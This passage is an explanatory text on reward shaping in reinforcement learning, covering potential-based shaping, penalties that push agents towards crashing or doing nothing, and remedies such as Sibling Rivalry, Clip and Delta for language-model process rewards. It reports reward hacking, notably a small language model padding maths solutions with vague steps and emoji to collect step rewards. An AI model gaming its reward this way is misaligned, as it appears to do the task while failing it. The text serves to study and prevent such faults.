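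Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal, and γ = 0.99. A rider 10 steps away has a potential of −10. Moving to 9 gives a reward of 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and moving back to 10 gives 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.9. With the second reward discounted by γ, the round trip earns the rider 1.09 − 0.891 = 0.199.

That is still positive, but the agent gets exactly as much for standing still as for moving forward and back. Each step spent at distance 10 gives a reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, and two such steps give 0.1 + 0.099 = 0.199. The table compares the three ways of rewarding progress over two steps from distance 10.

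| Behaviour over two steps | Approach only | Equal charges | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step nearer, one step back | 1 | 0.01 | 0.199 |
| One step back, one step nearer | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.199 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0.199 |
| Two steps nearer | 1.99 | 1.99 | 2.159 |

With potential-based shaping, the three behaviours that end where they began earn the same. Two steps nearer earn more for now, but the advantage is temporary, as the sum over a whole episode shows. Write s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on for the states the agent passes through. The discounted shaping rewards are

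[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After T steps, only the two ends of the sum are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, so the agent receives −Φ(s₀) in total, whatever it does. A rider that starts at distance 10 therefore receives a total of 10 whether it stands still forever, receiving 0.1 per step, or goes straight to the goal in ten steps.

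*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that individual moves around a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards, but looping cannot raise the total above what any other policy gets. This corrects a common misstatement of the result, that a cycle generates no shaping reward.

### The theorem and its conditions

Shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given starting state, so it cannot change their ranking. This implies the theorem of Ng and colleagues that a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it. Differences in return also stay the same size, so a policy that is nearly optimal under one reward is equally close to optimal under the other.

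The potential does not have to be accurate. A designer could give high potentials to the worst states and the best policy would still be the same. But the theorem has several conditions:

- The shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the agent's return.
- In tasks that end, every terminal state must have a potential of zero, a requirement that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) credits to Grześ (2017).
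- In endless discounted tasks, the potential must be bounded, or at least grow slowly enough for discounting to outweigh it.
- Without discounting, Klassen's version requires every policy to reach a final state eventually, with no further rewards after that.

Because the potential must be 0 at every terminal state, an agent can earn a shaping reward for failing. Suppose falling over ends the episode and the rider falls 4 metres from the goal. The potential rises from −4 to 0, so the fall earns a shaping reward of 4, which brings the total to what it would have been if the rider had arrived. If the designer left the potential at −4, a fall there would receive less shaping reward than an arrival, and the shaping would favour some endings over others. Since the total shaping reward is the same for both endings, the task's own reward has to make falling unattractive.

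The potential may also change during training, for example as the designer's estimate of each state improves. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the formula uses the potential each state had when the agent reached it.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a difference of potentials is the only way to change the rewards for moves between states without making the agent prefer a worse policy in some task. Other bonuses or charges may still be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

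### The theorem protects exploits too

The guarantee is relative to the designer's original reward, which is itself a proxy. The shaped reward and the original rank all policies in the same order, so they are unhackable with respect to each other, in the sense introduced by Skalse and colleagues. Both can rank policies differently from how the designer would, and they do so for the same policies.

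In the earlier example, the intended strategy is worth 9, the jackpot exploit 100 and the reliable exploit 9.9. If all three start in a state with a potential of −10, shaping adds 10 to each value, making them 19, 110 and 19.9, so the jackpot exploit is still best by the same margin. Likewise, a potential based on progress around the CoastRunners course would not change the lagoon loop's lead in points.

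*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) deliberately uses this property. The paper studies how a simulated cleaning agent exploits its reward, and adds potential-based shaping to help the agent learn to move around. Because this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, it adds no new difference between the proxy and the true objective, though it also doesn't remove the existing one.

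Shaping can, however, change whether training finds an exploit. An agent that gives up on the jackpot exploit after 200 failures has an 18 per cent chance of succeeding before then. If shaping leads it to the intended strategy so quickly that it tries the exploit only 50 times, the chance falls to 5 per cent. But one success still brings the full, uncapped reward. A potential that is high near the exploit would make discovery more likely.

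To make an optimal exploit suboptimal, the designer has to change the reward in a way the theorem does not cover. Suppose the rider who earns 1 for each metre of approach also gets 20 per lap from a flaw in the underlying reward. If the rider loses 1 for each metre of retreat, and there is no discounting, a lap with 60 metres of approach and 60 of retreat still earns the 20. If the rider loses 1.5 per metre of retreat, the same lap loses 30 in shaping reward, for a net loss of 10. Only the part of the penalty that exceeds the reward for approach discourages the exploit, and that part takes the reward outside the potential-based form.

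The same excess charge applies to a rider who is heading for the goal. If the only road to the goal first leads 60 metres away from it, around a lake, the rider loses 30 on the detour. If reaching the goal earns less than 30 in total, the rider does better not to set out, so the charge removes the exploit but also means the intended ride is no longer optimal.

Bonuses outside the potential-based form have a similar effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which tests shaping rewards written by a language model, notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route an agent prefers. For example, if a route through the milestone is worth 8 and a route that avoids it is worth 9, a bonus of 2 makes the agent prefer the first.

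### How shaping speeds up learning

If potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its benefit has to come from helping the agent find that policy sooner. Without shaping, a rider who starts 10 steps from the goal and is rewarded only on arrival gets zero for every early move. With the potential above, the rider gets 1.09 for a step forward, 0.1 for standing still and −0.89 for a step back, so the rewards for the first few moves already indicate the direction of the goal.

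Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving an agent shaping rewards has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to its initial value estimates. Two agents, one trained each way, make the same updates throughout training, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. Shaping therefore helps in the same way as a good first guess about the value of each state. The equivalence holds when the agent stores a separate estimate for each state and action, but it does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

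The best guess is the true optimal value of every state. With that as the potential, every state's shaped value under the best policy is zero, and the agent needs to look only one step ahead to choose well. If the designer knew these values, the agent would not need to learn, but the designer can often approximate them.

Ng and colleagues tested such approximations in a grid world where the start and the goal are in opposite corners and each step gives a reward of −1. A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. Random moves mostly cancel out, so an agent heading for the goal advances about 0.8 squares per step. They set the potential of each square to minus its distance from the goal, in squares, divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid the start is 18 squares from the goal, so its potential is −22.5, close to the true expected total reward for the trip. They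 also tried half this potential.

In a harder version the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal is a poor guide there, because the agent has to go elsewhere first. The potential instead estimated the remaining share of the work:

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) · t,

where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the final goal directly. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 at the start to −20 after two flags. Klassen concludes that thinking in terms of potentials helps designers find useful shaping functions in practice.

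### When shaping does not help

A poor potential cannot change the best policy, but it can delay learning indefinitely. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which gets its potentials from a language model, notes that shaping may direct exploration away from the productive parts of the environment. The paper leaves open whether its own potentials speed up or slow learning.

Even a potential that ranks states correctly can mislead an agent early in training. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, γ = 0.99, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. The agent receives a shaping reward of 10.99 for moving a metre closer and 9.01 for moving a metre away. Approaching earns more, as it should. But if the agent's initial estimates are all zero and it happens to try retreating first, retreating will look much better than the untested actions, and the agent may keep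 doing it for a while.

Adding 1,000 to every potential except the goal's solves this at the start, where a step toward the goal then gets a reward of 0.99 and a step away gets −0.99. Because the goal is a terminal state, its potential must stay at zero, so the last metre now carries a penalty of 999. The total is correct, but a learner may avoid the final step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats how a potential's scale and offset relate to the agent's initial value estimates as a central factor in whether shaping works.

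The learning algorithm also matters, because shaping rewards help most when an agent updates its estimates after single steps. Methods such as PPO commonly compute advantages from the rewards of many steps, and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) notes that the intermediate shaping terms then cancel without affecting learning. In the extreme case, where the agent uses the return of the whole episode, shaping adds 10 to the return of every attempt that starts at distance 10. It also adds 10 to the expected return, so the advantages don't change. The paper applies its shaping to Soft Actor-Critic, which learns from individual transitions.

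The same cancellation occurs in GRPO if the designer adds up exact shaping rewards over each complete answer. All answers to a prompt start from the same state and receive the same constant, which disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Language-model training therefore has to use the intermediate rewards differently. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, does so with a potential-based signal, but treats the theorem as a supporting argument rather than a guarantee. The method normalises the signal within groups and only approximates each state's value.

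Evidence from large systems is limited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most work on speeding up learning with potential-based shaping used grid worlds or other systems with few variables, while robotics relied mainly on ordinary shaping rewards. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) write that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping, which is unbiased, and that most design rewards by hand from what they know about the task and accept that these may change the best policy.

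### Guidance that fades during training

Gupta and colleagues wanted the speed of handcrafted guidance without permanently changing the agent's goal. They started from UCBVI, an algorithm that encourages exploration by adding a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. The bonus fades roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tries. But without further knowledge, UCBVI has to explore nearly everything.

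Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, uses the designer's estimate Ṽ(s) of the best return available from each state in two ways. It makes the bonus larger where the estimate is high, and it clips the agent's own value estimate for a state at βṼ(s). The factor β allows for the true optimal value being up to β times the designer's estimate. If the designer's estimate for a state is 4 and β is 1.5, the agent never values that state above 6. Once it is clear that another choice is worth more than 6, the agent stops going to that state and to any states it can reach only through it.

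They prove an upper bound on regret, the return lost during training compared with always following the best policy. The bound's leading term depends on the number of states the designer's estimates cannot rule out, which may be far smaller than the total number of states.

Their experiments used three small mazes with no randomness, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Combining clipping with scaling the bonus gave the lowest regret. Clipping alone usually came next, ahead of scaling the bonus alone and the unmodified algorithm. The benefit was large in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and the estimates can rule out the half without the goal. It was much smaller in a single corridor, because all exploration there leads the same way.

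Error factors of 1.2 and 1.5 had little effect on performance, but very large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors with few paths to the goal. The algorithm could also choose β during training, and its results were similar to those with a known β unless the errors were large.

These results show what good guidance can achieve, but the designer's estimates in the experiments were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors. A real designer would have to produce estimates of that quality without knowing the optimal values.

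The clipping also resembles a cap and could in principle keep an agent away from an exploit, although Gupta and colleagues did not study this. Suppose an exploit worth 100 pays out only after the agent enters a state that the designer estimates is worth 1. With β = 1.5, the agent values that state at no more than 1.5 and prefers the intended strategy, which it values at 9. The designer's estimate violates the assumption behind the regret bound, because the state is actually worth 100 in proxy reward. The same kind of error would also keep the agent away from a legitimate strategy worth 100 that the designer had not thought of.

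## How penalties create new distortions

A penalty large enough to discourage an exploit can also discourage the agent from doing the task, as it did for the rider who had to go around a lake. Some of these side effects change which policy is best, while others don't change it but keep the agent from learning it.

### Ending the episode to stop the losses

Designers often penalize an agent for every step so that it works quickly. Suppose the penalty is 1 per step, the goal is 100 steps away and reaching it earns a reward of 50. Finishing returns −100 + 50 = −50. Crashing on the first step ends the episode and adds a penalty of 10, for a return of −11, so the agent does better to crash. Finishing is the better choice only if the crash penalty exceeds 49, or 249 for an agent early in training that needs 300 steps. Capping the goal reward at 10 makes this worse, because finishing in 100 steps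 then returns −90.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general result for an idealised agent that knows its environment. The agent seeks certain immediate death if all rewards are negative and avoids it if none are. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's best behaviour in a task that never ends, but in a task that can end, it can make an agent that avoids death seek it, or the reverse.

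Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that reward formulas can favour either staying in an episode or ending it in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive. Because the agent gets zero reward after an episode ends, the first formula favours staying in the episode and the second favours ending it, whatever the discriminator has learned.

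In one example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can step back from state 2 to state 1 once before going on to the goal, which lets it collect the reward for the first move twice. With rewards of 0.30 for the first move, about 0 for the step back and 0.48 for the last move, and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the longer route returns 1.06.

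The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, an agent reached about a third of the expert's score with an untrained discriminator that gave every action a D of 0.5, because the agent earned some reward at every step. On simulated robot-arm tasks that call for speed, the same reward formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

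Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by giving a separate reward to the state that follows the end of an episode. The discriminator learns this reward from where the expert's episodes end. The arm then learned quickly. A designer who writes the reward by hand can let the step cost continue after a crash but not after success. With γ = 0.99, this lowers the discounted return for crashing in the first example to −110, compared with about −45 for finishing.

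When the agent expects positive rewards, ending the episode acts as a penalty. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy while an expert could press an emergency stop. When the stop ended the episode, the policy learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else and its success rate collapsed, even though interventions carried no penalty of their own. Treating the stop as a break in the recording fixed this, because the critic then still counted the value of the state that followed.

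### Potential left over at the end

Potential-based shaping has a related fault if the last state has a nonzero potential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting state with a potential of 0, and without discounting, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the agent chooses the goal with no reward. If both goals have a potential of 0, the returns are 0 and 100.

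Cancelling only the shaping reward for the final move is not enough, because the potential of the state before the goal then stays in the total. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also requires the potential to be zero when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. The potential can stay if the critic still counts the value of the next state, as in the robot repair, because that value already accounts for the potential. When a network learns the potential, the designer has to impose the zero explicitly, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out.

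Reward shaping can also reward failure, as it did for the rider who fell near the goal. In *Reward Machines* (2020), an agent has to fetch coffee without breaking decorations, and breaking one ends the episode. The agent receives a shaping reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has the coffee and 1.0 afterwards. The best policy does not change, but an agent that has just begun learning still receives a positive reward for an accident.

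*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) rejects setting the final potential to zero for a different reason. If only the goal has a reward, this gives every failed episode the same return, so the agent can't learn from the return how close it came. The method keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, which pushes the agent more strongly towards the goal but loses the guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy.

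### Detours that look like mistakes

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley has to reach the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to climb it directly. It must first reverse up the left-hand hill to gain speed.

Suppose the goal is 10 metres to the right, and the car reaches it by climbing 2 metres to the right, rolling back 8 and then running forward 16. If the reward is −1 for each metre of retreat, 0 for each metre of approach and 5 for reaching the goal, the trip returns 5 − 8 = −3. The best policy is then to stay put, which returns 0. If each metre of approach also earns 1, the trip returns 18 − 8 + 5 = 15, so driving to the goal is better than staying put.

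A potential-based penalty can't make staying put the best policy, but it can still mislead the learner. If the potential is minus the distance, the car earns −0.89 for its first metre backwards and 0.1 for standing still, just as the bicycle rider does. The car recovers the loss when it rolls forward, but an agent that explores little may never back up far enough to discover that a run-up helps.

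*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* shows that adding a potential-based shaping reward is equivalent to changing the agent's initial Q-values. The agent in effect starts with lower estimates for the left-hand slope, and only experience there can correct them. A better potential would be the car's total energy, calculated from its height and speed, because that rises as the car swings higher on either side.

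### Traps near the goal

Penalising distance from the goal creates the same problem when a wall blocks the direct route. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) studies a reward that depends on where an episode ends. The agent gets 1 if it finishes within a set radius of the goal, and otherwise gets minus its remaining distance. Reaching the goal is still the best outcome, but an agent that stops against the wall 2 metres from the goal gets −2, while one that gets halfway round and stops 8 metres away gets −8. Training therefore favours stopping at the wall unless the agent happens to complete the whole route.

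Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. Each failed attempt then receives

min(0, −distance to the goal + distance to where the other attempt ended).

If both attempts end at the wall, 0.1 metres apart, each gets −1.9. If one ends at the wall and the other halfway round, 7 metres away, the one halfway round gets −8 + 7 = −1 and the one at the wall gets 0. But the algorithm leaves the attempt closer to the goal out of the update unless it reached the goal or ended very near the other attempt. The attempt at the wall is therefore left out, and the update no longer favours ending there.

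The ceiling of 0 caps the reward, so no failed attempt can match a success by straying far from its sibling. The correction also fades by itself once one attempt reaches the goal, because the two distances in the formula are then nearly equal for the other attempt, which gets about 0 if it fails.

Trott and colleagues tested this with PPO in two mazes, one for a moving point and one for a simulated four-legged robot, with five runs in each. PPO never reached the goal with the plain distance reward, but reached it in every run with Sibling Rivalry. Hindsight Experience Replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended up, found the goal in one run of the first maze and three of the second. A curiosity bonus succeeded in two runs of the second.

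The method needs complete episodes and control over the start and the goal. In long U-shaped mazes, where almost every point on the correct route is farther from the goal than the trap, it worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for including the closer attempt.

### When doing nothing is free

In another task from the same experiments, this one without a wall, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. If the picture has 10 lit pixels and the grid starts dark, switching a random pixel increases the distance 159 times in 169. PPO soon stopped switching pixels and never made progress. In a Minecraft building task, it stopped placing blocks within roughly 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry prevented both failures.

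The continuous version of Mountain Car penalises effort. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1a², where the acceleration a lies between −1 and 1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 100. An agent that reaches the goal after 100 steps at full throttle gets a return of 90, while one that fails after 1,000 steps at full throttle gets −100. Staying still returns 0, which is better on average than these attempts unless more than about 53 per cent of them succeed. Driving efficiently to the goal is still the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned to do so.

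Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured the effect on DDPG, an algorithm that explores by adding noise to what it has learned. Across 1,000 trials per method, DDPG reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22 per cent of trials with noise on its actions and in 42 per cent with noise on its network's parameters. A method that tried varied behaviours without using the reward always reached the goal within that limit, taking about 3,800 steps on average. It usually did so while its policies were still essentially random.

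The compared methods differ in how they explore as well as in how they use the reward, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap. Other results still suggest that it contributes. In *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), policies for this kind of task ended up either at the goal or motionless at the bottom of the valley. When Colas and colleagues gave DDPG the data from the reward-blind search, it improved only slightly and still performed worse than the search alone.

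When a reward penalizes energy use, doing nothing can be the optimal policy. Suppose a simulated pedestrian in a crowd uses 1 unit of energy per second standing still and 1 + v² walking at speed v. The most efficient speed is 1 metre per second, which uses 2 units per metre, so reaching a goal 10 metres away takes 20 units. Standing still for a whole 15-second episode takes only 15. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a final penalty equal to the energy needed to walk the remaining distance, which raises the total penalty for standing still to 35.

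A variant of that penalty uses the agent's own average speed towards the goal, with a minimum of 0.1 metres per second. Without this minimum, an agent that had moved away from the goal would have a negative average speed, and the penalty would become a reward.

It can be hard to choose the size of a penalty for a driving agent. Suppose a completed trip earns 1, a parked car earns 0 and a crash carries a penalty of 1,000. A beginner that crashes on one trip in ten averages about −99 per trip and learns to stay parked. With a penalty of 5, it averages 0.4 and keeps practising. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Once the agent crashes on only one trip in 10,000, it averages 0.9 even with the full penalty.

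### Signs of a bad penalty

A falling return does not show which of these distortions has occurred, and a designer may miss them when the return is rising, because an agent that learns to crash early is improving its return. The table lists the signs to expect when the designer also records how episodes end and splits the return into its components.

| Distortion | Episode length | How episodes end | Components of the return |
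|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit | Falls | More crashes or falls | Step costs shrink, crash penalties become common |
| Leftover potential | Varies | One poor ending dominates | Shaping reward is high, task reward is low |
| Blocked detour or local trap | Often the time limit | Final positions cluster away from the goal | Distance reward levels off |
| Inaction | The time limit | Almost no successes or accidents | Charges for acting approach zero |

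Designers can automate some checks for badly shaped rewards. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a language model writes a shaping reward, an agent trains on it briefly, and the language model revises the reward in response to any warnings. One warning appears when the mean reward exceeds 0.5 but fewer than 20 per cent of episodes succeed, which suggests that the agent is collecting shaping rewards without doing the task. Another appears when the mean reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 per cent, which suggests that the shaping is too weak.

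The second warning could mislead a designer who uses penalties. A parked car has a return of 0, and an agent that crashes immediately has a return of −11. Neither has any successes, so both would trigger the warning, even though the penalties are too strong. Episode length distinguishes the two cases.

With this procedure, success on a task with a key and a locked door rose from 2.3 per cent without shaping to 97.6 per cent. Much of the gain may have come from the list of common faults in the prompt. When the one-shot version received the same list, revision had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons. The success-based warnings also gave false alarms on running tasks, which have no clear point of success.

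*RF-Agent* (2026) tracks each component of the reward, along with the task score and episode length. It advises that training cannot optimise a component as written if its value barely changes. A movement penalty stuck at zero would fit that description, but it could also mean that the agent has stopped moving. *RDA* (2026) has a vision-language model watch the agent's behaviour, which could show whether it has stopped, but each candidate reward needs a full training run.

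Small test tasks can show whether the learning code is at fault. *DERAIL* (2020) uses a three-state world in which the agent can continue or end the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

Some checks on a reward can be done without training an agent. Knox and colleagues calculated the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of one that stays parked. Seven of the nine published driving rewards that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences, but warns that the metric can mislead if the stated preferences are inaccurate.

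### Whether better penalties are enough

A defender of penalties can argue that all of these distortions are faults of particular penalties, each with a known repair. This is largely right for early exits and leftover potentials, because the designer can correct the value of an episode's ending without knowing much about how the agent will learn.

The defence is weaker for traps and inaction. In continuous Mountain Car, driving to the goal already earns more reward than parking, so correcting the ranking would not help. Whether a penalty is too large depends on the agent's current skill, so the same crash penalty can be ruinous early in training and appropriate later.

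*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even slightly rewarding a means to a goal as if it were the goal itself can cause severe misalignment. The danger arises when the agent can visit the most rewarding states only rarely but can often visit valuable states with little reward of their own. Suppose an agent can earn 100 once every 100 steps, an average of 1 per step, and must pass a waypoint each time. If the designer adds 1.5 for every step at the waypoint, waiting there earns 1.5 per step, while doing the task earns only 1.015. In an endless task, subtracting 1.5 for every step spent elsewhere has the same effect. The result is theoretical, and the paper leaves the question of how often this happens in real environments to future work.

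Published work suggests that designers often miss such faults. Knox and colleagues found reward shaping in 13 of 19 papers on autonomous driving. They examined eight of these closely, and none discussed whether the shaping preserved the best policy. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. This probably removes the most obvious loopholes, but it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and the reward's effects in other settings remain untested.

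## Caps and subtraction combined in step-by-step rewards

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the designer can reward only the final answer or also score each step. These step scores, or process rewards, help locate mistakes during training. They also bring back the problem of the boat in the lagoon, because the model can collect more of them by writing a longer solution. Researchers have tested capping the scores, subtracting them from one another, and doing both in a single set of experiments.

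### A model that earned reward for every step

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics questions. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5. A process reward model, a network trained to judge whether a step is correct, added up to 1 for each step.

The model learned to pad its solutions. One solution opened with vague steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Its later steps were single words or emoji that scored 0.12 to 0.20, and its return was 146.42. Six steps that score 0.95 each earn more reward than a correct answer, as do 42 meaningless steps that score 0.12 each. After one pass through the training questions, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, had fallen from 24.9 to 11.2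 per cent.

The training labels may explain why vague steps scored so well. Another model tried to complete the solution from each step eight times, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing leaves the problem as solvable as before, so it tends to get the same label as the previous step.

Two common remedies did not reliably stop padding. Gao and colleagues padded solutions by hand and compared the returns. With a fixed penalty per step, padded solutions could still receive higher returns than the originals. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough, probably because repeating a high-scoring step raises the average.

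### Clip

Their first method, Clip, replaces each score r with

min(r − η, 0),

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. This equals min(r, η) − η, a per-step cap of η followed by a charge of η for every step. The cap alone would not stop padding, but the charge removes the most that a step can earn, so the total can never exceed zero.

With a threshold of 0.9, the vague steps that scored 0.97 and 0.98 earn 0, and a meaningless step that scored 0.12 earns −0.78, so padding with such steps does not increase the total reward.

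But because no step can earn more than zero, Clip can favour solutions with too few steps, a mild form of the early exit that step penalties cause. Suppose a careful solution has ten steps that score 0.8 each, while a guess has one such step. With the same threshold, the careful solution loses 1 and the guess loses 0.1. Since a correct answer earns 5, the careful solution has the higher expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 18 percentage points.

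Gao and colleagues do not report this under Clip. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (*Stop Summation*, 2025) did see solutions shrink to one step or none when they trained on process rewards, but they used a different rule.

### Delta

The second method, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps, the reward for step k is

- r_k − r_(k+1) if k is less than K − 1,
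- r_k if k is K − 1,
- 0 if k is K, because the reward for the final answer already covers the last step.

The intermediate scores cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving a total of r₁, the score of the first step. Delta subtracts in the opposite direction, so the model can still gain up to 1 by writing a high-scoring first step, which is small compared with the 5 for a correct answer.

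Gao and colleagues prove that the return from step k onwards is r_k plus the reward for the final answer, so later step scores cannot raise an earlier step's return. The theorem also implies a weakness that they do not discuss. Suppose the model has worked out the answer. It can state the answer for a return of 5, or first write another vague step that scores 0.9, for a return of 5.9 if the correct answer follows.

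The solution's total reward is the same either way, because Delta subtracts the 0.9 from the preceding step's reward. But the update for the vague step counts only rewards from that step onwards, so it misses the deduction, and at every point writing one more step looks slightly better than finishing.

Applying Clip before Delta removes this advantage. With a threshold of 0.9, the vague step has a return of 5, the same as finishing at once, and a meaningless step that scores 0.12 has a return of 4.22.

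### Accuracy with each method

The table gives accuracy on MATH after training with each reward. The first column of figures is for answers where the model chose the most likely token at each point, and the second is for answers where it sampled tokens from its probabilities. Every trained model also received the reward for correct answers.

| Reward added to the correct-answer reward | Most likely tokens (%) | Sampled tokens (%) |
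|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| None | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Score for the whole solution from a reward model | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Process rewards, after one pass | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Normalised process rewards, after two passes | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Normalised process rewards, after five passes | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

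Clip and Delta each prevented the collapse, while normalising the scores only delayed it. The evidence that process rewards then improve on the correct-answer reward is weaker, because the combination leads by only 0.86 points in the first column and each figure has a standard error of about 0.65 points on the 5,000 test problems. The differences among Clip, Delta and the combination are too small to rank them.

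Gao and colleagues also trained five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, adding the cap and subtraction together raised accuracy on MATH by an average of 0.4 points when the most likely token was chosen at each step and 1.2 points when tokens were sampled. Sampled accuracy rose for every model, which makes a small real benefit more plausible.

### Clipping before subtracting

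Gao and colleagues clip the scores first and then subtract. The reverse order can create a new exploit. Suppose an agent earns the undiscounted change in potential at each move as it goes round a loop of states with potentials 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0.

| Method | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Total per loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences, no clipping | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
| Differences, then clipped to between −1 and 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
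| Potentials capped at 2, then differences | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Clipping the differences removes two-thirds of the loss on the last move. The agent can then earn net reward by gaining potential slowly and losing it all at once, much as the bicycle rider did when retreat carried no penalty. Capping the potentials before subtracting avoids this, because the capped values are also potentials and their differences still sum to zero around the loop. With Delta's reversed subtraction, the agent would instead gain from a sudden rise in score followed by a slow decline.

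The lower limit causes the problem. An upper limit on the differences can only reduce rewards, so it cannot make this kind of loop profitable, though it can penalise fast progress. An agent that gains 3 in one move and then loses 1 in each of three moves would earn 1 − 3 = −2 under an upper limit of 1.

The same mistake is easy to make with an Atari agent that clips every reward to between −1 and 1. A designer who adds potential-based shaping should clip only the game's reward, before adding the shaping reward.

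### Rewarding progress

A step can be correct without being useful, so scores for correctness can reward padding. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead rewards each step by how much it changes the chance that a second policy, called the prover, will reach the right answer. If the prover would succeed 40 per cent of the time before a step and 60 per cent after it, the step earns 0.2. Restating the question earns about zero with a capable prover, however often the model does it.

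The prover's chance of success acts as a potential. Over a whole solution, its changes add up to 1 minus the starting chance if the answer is right, and 0 minus the starting chance if it is wrong. Padding the solution changes neither total. Training credits each step with its own progress and the eventual outcome, much as Delta credits each step with its own score. But an empty step earns 0 for progress, whereas it might have scored 0.9 for correctness.

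The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a good step raises the trained model's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, and the prover makes K attempts and keeps any correct one. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 34 to 59 per cent, so the step's reward is 0.25. With K = 100, the prover almost always succeeds with or without the step, so the reward is about 0.00003. Using the trained model as the prover adds nothing, because training on outcomes already estimates the same advantages.

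Setlur and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They report more than 6 per cent higher accuracy and five to six times better sample efficiency than with a reward model that scores only the outcome. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had gained only 1 to 2 per cent.

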